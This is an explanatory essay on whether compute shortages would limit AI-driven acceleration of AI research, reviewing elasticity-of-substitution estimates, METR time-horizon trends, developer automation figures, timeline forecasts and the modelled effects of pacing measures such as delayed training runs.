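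| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 270× | no limit |

The ceiling also depends on the weight of compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 1 divided by that weight, which equals compute's share of research spending for a developer that minimises its costs. If compute takes two-thirds of the budget, unlimited labour can raise output by at most 50%.

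Higher research output speeds up progress, but it doesn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because good ideas may get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this as

**rate of improvement ∝ (algorithm quality)^*φ* × (research output)^*λ***

If *φ* is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. If *λ* is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which can then improve the algorithms further.

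When the elasticity is above 1, progress keeps accelerating if *φ* + *λ* exceeds 1. If the elasticity is below 1, research output hits a ceiling, and progress keeps accelerating only if *φ* alone exceeds 1. If it did, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. With *φ* at 0.5 and research output at its ceiling, the growth rate would halve each time algorithms became four times better.

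### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's research compute per employee changed as salaries rose relative to the price of computing.

The elasticity was 2.58 when compute was measured in raw operations, so labour could easily replace compute. It was −0.10 when compute was measured in frontier experiments, meaning the number of runs as large as the company's current training runs that its research compute could support. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

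The answers differ because, relative to salaries, a unit of arithmetic became much cheaper, while a single experiment at frontier scale became more expensive because training runs grew so fast. Over the same period, compute took a growing share of companies' spending. If the price that matters is that of arithmetic, companies responded to the lower price by buying so much more that the share rose, which is how buyers behave when one input can replace another. If it is the price of an experiment, they spent a larger share on compute even as it became more expensive, as buyers do with something they can't do without.

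The frontier-experiment estimate rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. The exact fraction doesn't affect the result, but keeping it constant means the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data. In reality it can change a lot, as it probably did at OpenAI between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why it accounts for 98% of the variation.

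The raw-compute estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a margin of error that includes 1. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, which would cap the speed-up from unlimited labour at about 300-fold, assuming equal weights. Whitfill and Wu advise caution about both results, and the data are consistent with either a tight bottleneck or almost none.

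### The case that compute need not block an acceleration

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson defends the possibility of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without extra hardware. The paper was published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, and responds to an essay from Epoch AI. That essay used an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, taken from studies of American manufacturing. Inputs with an elasticity that low are strong complements, so the essay argued that the acceleration would die out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

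He defines an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, that is more than ten years of progress, so research would have to average over ten times its current speed. With the manufacturing elasticity and equal weights, even unlimited labour could not make research six times as fast.

Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that the manufacturing figure applies. It comes from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated research could change that ratio by several factors of ten. It also measures the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher were as good as the best instead of the median, and their median answer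 was sixfold.

He also finds the low ceilings implausible. An AI workforce could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early, and it could make all the software it uses more efficient. A washing-machine factory has far fewer such opportunities. Researchers also need only one productive route to better AI, so they could choose the one that relied least on experiments.

His most important technical point is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Under Whitfill and Wu's frontier measure, this benefit disappears because better algorithms also raise the capability that a frontier run reaches. Researchers who need to test ideas on the newest and largest models would gain no extra experiments.

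Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against a strict compute bottleneck, but it is weaker if growing compute produced much of the measured progress, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest. A review by a University of Chicago team, published by Epoch AI, also found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

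In what he calls a rough research note, Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10–40% chance of an explosion by his definition. He says the exact value within this range makes little difference early on, but the table suggests it matters fairly soon. With a thousand times the labour, research runs 10 times as fast at 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1.

Training time is another obstacle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that each new generation of AI could take months to train, though it expects workarounds. If every generation took 90 days, four would fit in a year, and each would have to be about 18 times as efficient as the last for efficiency to rise 100,000-fold. A developer could use part of each gain to shorten the next training run, but that would leave less for improving capability.

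### Replies from Epoch AI

In Epoch AI's *AI software progress* (November 2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, the economist who had estimated the elasticity with Wu, describe the data and assumptions behind the debate as "shakier than most people realize". For example, researchers have often measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. The usual models also imply that an enormous workforce could make enormous progress at once, although some experiments have to be run in sequence.

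Ho and Whitfill also considered an elasticity of exactly 1, where compute imposes no ceiling. They estimate that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending, which leaves labour with a weight of one-third. A hundredfold rise in labour would then increase research output 4.6-fold, compared with tenfold if the weights were equal. This weighting cuts the strength of the feedback loop to a third and puts all their central estimates below the level needed for an explosion, so even a moderate bottleneck could be enough to prevent one.

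In some models, the answer is built into the assumptions. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat experimental compute as the only input to research, which rules out a software-driven acceleration. Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out to study a different limit. Research involves many tasks that can't replace one another, so the tasks only people can do hold back the rest.

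### How strong is the feedback loop?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026 by a group of economists that includes both Whitfill and Wu, tries to get round the dispute over the elasticity. It asks how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable, whatever the reason. Its test for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that continues without more people or chips, multiplies three quantities:

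**return to research × rise in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per rise in algorithmic efficiency > 1**

A "point" is one unit on Epoch AI's capabilities index, roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The economists set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points, so the loop sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

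For comparison, Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, up from little or no clear benefit at the start of that period. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, each extra point would lead to slightly more than half a point in the next round, so the gains would shrink toward zero.

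The economists think even 9% is too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The figure also measures the productivity of staff, not of research as a whole. If labour has a weight of one-third and the elasticity is 1, making staff four times as productive raises research output only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

But the threshold is just as uncertain. Ho's best guess, once post-training is included, is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on the lower estimate of algorithmic progress. The economists also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the current gain.

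An acceleration might be brief for two reasons. First, AI may improve only some parts of the process. If two necessary steps each use half the compute and AI removes almost all the compute needed for one, the total only falls by about half. Second, agents may run out of easy improvements. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors could keep going, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents' results come from a single run and might change with a better model or a different task.

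### What the companies measure

OpenAI has published the most detail about how much of its research AI has taken over. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday worked by people in its research organisation. Before June, the agents ran for less time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown that the extra running time produces a matching amount of research.

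If an hour of agent time were worth as much as an hour of human time, which is a generous assumption, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human labour. With fixed compute and equal weights, research output would rise 1.6-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, twofold at 1 and 2.3-fold at 2. These results are too close together for us to learn much about the elasticity from the effects of automation so far. The dispute over its value will matter far more if AI labour grows another hundredfold.

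In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and top users had bills of $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

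The 46% covers only tasks researchers chose to hand over. They may keep back work they expect agents to fail at, which would make the figure too high for research in general. The success rate could also stay flat while agents improve, as researchers trust them with harder work. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases.

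If a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks, and agents did 46% of them without taking any of the researcher's time, the researcher would finish the work 1.85 times as fast. With a weight of one-third for labour, an elasticity of 1 and fixed compute, research output would rise by about 23%. Checking the agents' work would reduce that gain, but agents could add to it by helping with tasks they can't finish alone.

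People also still direct much of the work. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. Fortune (2026) reports that only a few users seemed comfortable running many agents, so part of the potential gain may come from people learning how.

OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its computing capacity had also grown a great deal. Its figures do not separate the effect of agents from the effect of that growth, so the record may not mean that agents have made compute less of a bottleneck. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

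An episode that month supports this. New security rules restricted work on the Astra model, and within a week the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. They evidently had many other experiments waiting, as we would expect if chips are scarcer than ideas, though some of those experiments may have been much less valuable.

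Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Technical workers in a wider METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code therefore look like a poor guide to research speed. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about what to do next with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Better judgement matters for the compute bottleneck because it means fewer wasted experiments.

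Google DeepMind has tried to measure overall progress directly with an internal index of capabilities. In October 2026 it reported that the index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its top executives, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

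Both statements can be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, the trend may have stayed steady only because AI is helping more. The company can't observe how fast it would have progressed with people alone. Executives also have reason to describe their products as powerful, so the measured trend deserves more weight than the interview.

Agents also fall short of replacing staff in tests outside the large developers. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capabilities index. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI does not train frontier models, so its tasks differ from those at OpenAI or Google.

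Developers could learn more about the elasticity by varying labour and compute separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Their answers would have to be precise, because with equal weights, doubling labour alone raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at 2. Giving some teams a hundred times as much agent labour on the same compute budget would show the difference much more clearly, since output would rise twofold at an elasticity of 0.5 and thirtyfold at 2.

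## How do forecasters turn these limits into dates?

To turn a chip shortage into a date, a forecaster needs a rule that links inputs to capability and a level of capability that counts as the goal. Early forecasters estimated when developers could afford to train something like a brain. Many recent forecasters extrapolate the length of task that models can complete, and they disagree about how much a slowdown in computing growth would slow that trend.

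### Compute as the yardstick

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a neural network comparable to a human brain. Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford that compute, allowing for better algorithms that would reduce the amount needed. The median estimate was 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

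Two later models kept the brain-based requirement and added the effect of AI speeding up research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports their forecasts. Tom Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI. With newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than he expected. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034 with its median settings.

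Cotra now works at METR and forecasts from its measurements of what models can do. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March, Cotra called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), after Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's figure for November was 27 hours, so the January forecast now looks fairly good, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

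### What a time horizon measures

METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon can still fail at some one-hour tasks and succeed at some that take a person a week.

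If the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate, then

**horizon after *t* months = horizon today × 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time)**

The doubling time has been shrinking. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) puts it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), puts it at 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

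METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In a re-analysis titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty about human completion times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, and the available data could not show whether it did.

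The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as the extrapolation requires.

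### A model in which compute sets the pace

Whitfill and colleagues built the clearest model of what a slowdown in compute would do to this trend. It has two equations:

***Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)**

***dA*/*dt* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ***

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the quality of algorithms, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. In the first equation, the horizon is some function of effective compute. In the second, *E* is experimental compute, *β* measures how much harder improvements become to find, and *λ* measures how much extra experiments help.

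The derivation starts with the second equation. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. If algorithms improve too slowly to keep up with experiments, this ratio rises and progress speeds up. If they improve too fast, the ratio falls and progress slows down. Growth therefore settles at the rate that keeps the ratio constant:

**growth of *A* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth of *E***

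At recent growth rates, half of any gap closes within months. Next, let *γ* be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The first equation then gives

**growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)**

If training and experimental compute both grow in step with a developer's total research compute, the two results combine into

**growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ* ÷ *β*) × growth of total research compute**

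Growth here means the rate of change of the logarithm, so halving it turns fourfold annual growth into twofold.

The horizon grows in proportion to compute only if *γ* stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that *γ* was constant between 2019 and 2025, because horizon and compute both grew at steady rates in that period. If *γ* remains constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the horizon.

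They estimate *γ* at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms would make the horizon 2.8 times as long. If *λ* ÷ *β* is 0.95, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as research compute. That fits OpenAI's data from 2018 to 2025, when the horizon and research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

The second equation has no term for labour, so the model excludes a software-only acceleration by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues say the model applies only until such an acceleration begins. When they added human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had grown 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI labour can grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year.

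### A test on two families of models

If *γ* is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line for models built with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family includes models of several sizes trained in much the same way. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. Llama models were also tested on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally tests models.

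A single slope fitted both model families well. After each combination of family and benchmark was given its own starting level, the shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, which cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. Correcting for how well each model balanced its size against its training data raised this to 95%.

The largest models fell slightly below the line, which may mean that *γ* declines as compute grows. The researchers do not consider the test decisive because it covered only two model families. It also tests only the first equation. Because it compares models that share the same algorithms, it can't test the doubtful part of the forecasting model, the claim that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress.

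The same framework gives a rough estimate of a factor of 3.5 per year for algorithmic progress, including post-training, with a confidence interval of 2 to 37.

### Four years' delay, in theory

Whitfill and colleagues turned the model into dates using OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information had reported. In that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth would stay at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that hardware would keep getting cheaper as before.

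On these assumptions, models can do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033. They would reach that point in 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. There is tentative evidence from the largest models that *γ* declines. If it does, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

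### The trend doubled its speed

These dates assume that the horizon doubles every seven months until compute slows. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so at that rate it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold if they double every seven months. For the model to explain tenfold growth, research compute would also have to grow about tenfold a year. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew only 3.2-fold to 4.5-fold in 2025, depending on how it is estimated. So either the constant linking compute to time horizons has changed, or something outside the model has sped up progress.

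Reinforcement learning is one possible explanation for the faster pace. Developers began to scale it up sharply in 2024, starting from a small share of their compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute. No such slowdown had appeared by November. Another possible explanation is AI's own contribution to research, which the model leaves out.

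Some of the acceleration may also be limited to certain fields. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

So the 2033 date is outdated, but the mechanism could still hold. A developer whose compute stopped growing would probably progress more slowly than it otherwise would, even if it started from a much faster pace than Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

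### From 27 hours to a month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times a 27-hour horizon. Growing that much takes log₂(6.2), or about 2.6, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a month in about 9.5 months. At half that growth rate, which is close to what forecasters considered normal in 2025, each doubling would take 7.2 months and the wait would be about 19 months.

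The table extends the calculation to longer tasks and adds a case in which growth does not halve until January 2028, close to when OpenAI's projected spending slows.

| Task length | Present rate continues | Growth halves at once | Growth halves in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 | September 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | August 2030 | June 2029 |
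| Ten years (20,000 hours) | September 2029 | August 2032 | June 2031 |

A slowdown in 2028 would not delay one-month tasks, because models would already be able to do them. It would delay one-year tasks by about nine months and ten-year tasks by nearly two years. A shortage can delay fewer milestones if AI progresses faster before the shortage begins.

This illustration assumes that each doubling is as hard as the last, that the horizon responds immediately to slower growth in compute, and that AI research does not speed up progress further. It also assumes that the 27-hour figure is exact. If the true figure is up to 2.3 times higher or lower, the wait for one-month tasks ranges from 5 to 14 months at the present rate, and from 10 to 28 months at half that rate.

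It also covers only tasks like METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizons also grew much more slowly between June and October than projected. The companies' tasks are messier than a benchmark's and may be closer to what general capability requires.

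The gap looks smaller at 50% reliability, but it still matters. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of roughly three hours. Reaching one-month tasks would take another 5.8 doublings, or 21 months even at METR's pace.

METR's own results show a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

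### Adding automated researchers

The AI Futures Project's model includes the feedback that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. Its inputs are training compute, experimental compute, human labour, AI labour and "research taste", which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It simulates three stages:

- An automated coder can replace a developer's entire programming staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher has the research taste of the best human researcher and can replace the research staff too.
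- In the last stage, AI improves itself. One milestone along the way is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

That last milestone is somewhat stricter than general capability.

Experiments need chips at every stage, though better research taste partly offsets a shortage. In the December 2025 version of the model, research taste alone was usually not enough to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. With median settings and no extra compute, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

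The project has also measured how much its assumptions about compute change the date. Its April 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the automated coder, in January 2027. The December version predicted December 2031, about five years later. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year of the difference, and the need for compute to run experiments accounted for about another. A smaller projected benefit from early automation added two years, and revised estimates of the time-horizon trend and similar quantities added the rest.

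Most of that shift has since reversed. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4–4.5 months, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put his median at November 2027, Brendan Halstead's at January 2029 and Eli Lifland's at January 2030.

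The August update no longer relied on time horizons alone, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo had recently lowered his own estimate of that horizon from three years to one, at 80% reliability. The forecasters also used AI developers' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift calculation, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

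### A forecast that moved in a week

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

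The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Their separate methods give dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate, and the latest comes from extrapolating what staff say about their own productivity.

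METR's estimate is the biggest single reason for the change, but it is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. A real doubling of the pace would justify much earlier dates, but a speed-up of 1.3 times would justify only a modest change.

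The group's earlier predictions had progress moving somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with AI 2027, a scenario the group published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026 they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group's August estimate was 70–90%.

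### When the money stops growing

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) starts from finance. The leading training system grew from about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022 to a planned 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. That is about 160 times as much computing power in four years, or 3.55 times a year. Most of this growth comes from spending:

**growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar**

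Compute per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov estimated that the 2026 system would cost $22–28 billion. If costs keep rising 2.35-fold a year, the 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which he considers borderline plausible, and the 2030 system would cost $770 billion. He does not expect anyone to pay that unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then.

Once spending stops growing, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At that slower rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years (log(2,000) ÷ log(1.4)), until around 2050. Nesov also expects natural text to run out around 2029, so compute added after that would improve pretraining less.

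One commenter on the essay expects a milder slowdown, with chip production still growing by 30% a year and the chips themselves improving by 20%. Compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year, which brings the date forward to about 2045. Another commenter points out that progress lags behind compute because developers take time to learn how to use what they have. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, this commenter would expect progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

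Nesov's hardware forecast was roughly right. At 2,090 watts of IT power per GPU, the 824 MW at OpenAI's Abilene site in November 2026 could run about 390,000 GPUs. His doubts about reinforcement learning now look weaker. He cited a study in which models without it overtook the trained versions when both could make many attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the task. This suggested that the training mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do. Since then, models have produced new mathematics, including the proof about matrix multiplication, which is hard to explain if reinforcement learning can add so little to what models can do.

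The forecasts put side by side look like this:

| | Whitfill and colleagues | AI Futures Project | Nesov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main inputs | Training and experimental compute | Compute, human and AI labour, research taste | Spending and compute per dollar |
| Effect of slower compute | Proportionally slower progress | Slower progress, which automated research can partly offset | Possibly decades more if AI falls short by about 2030 |
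| Main date | One-month tasks in 2033 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Slowdown after 2028, next 2,000-fold increase by 2050 |

The last two are more compatible than they look, because a superhuman researcher that arrived in 2027 would arrive before Nesov's slowdown begins. His argument matters most if AI misses that date, and the August forecasts, which have long tails, give that a substantial probability. Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030, but he left a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

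### Six weeks late, two or three days lost

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026). The AI Futures Project estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of a six-week delay (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

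Delaying a training run by six weeks can delay its result by less than six weeks, mainly because research continues while the run waits. Researchers can use the chips for experiments or reinforcement learning, then start the run with better methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, six weeks of research makes training about 13% more efficient, so a 90-day run needs about 11 fewer days to reach the same result. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the run needs about 21 fewer days, which recovers half the delay.

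The remaining delay can shrink further if the dangerous model comes after the postponed one. A later model depends on the chips and methods available when its training begins, and postponing an earlier run changes these only slightly. The dangerous model would be delayed by the full six weeks only if every later step had to wait for the postponed model.

In the group's estimates for other measures, delays matter more when they affect research itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the cap in the last row.

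| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Every new model waits 14 days before it can help with AI research | 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to a top-expert-dominating AI |
| Every new model waits 60–90 days | 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
| Research on capabilities gets at most 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

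Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. It is a third as long as the pretraining delay but has a much larger modelled effect, because it delays the feedback from each AI model to the next. These estimates come from a forecasting model whose predictions had differed from events only weeks earlier, so their ranking is more reliable than their exact sizes.

A rough calculation supports the estimate for the cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, a developer spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, so capping that share at 15% would cut research compute by a factor of 4.3. The leading developers' compute grows by about the same factor in a little over a year. A general chip shortage would be more like this cap, while a delay to a single data centre would be more like the postponed run, as long as the developer had other chips to use in the meantime.
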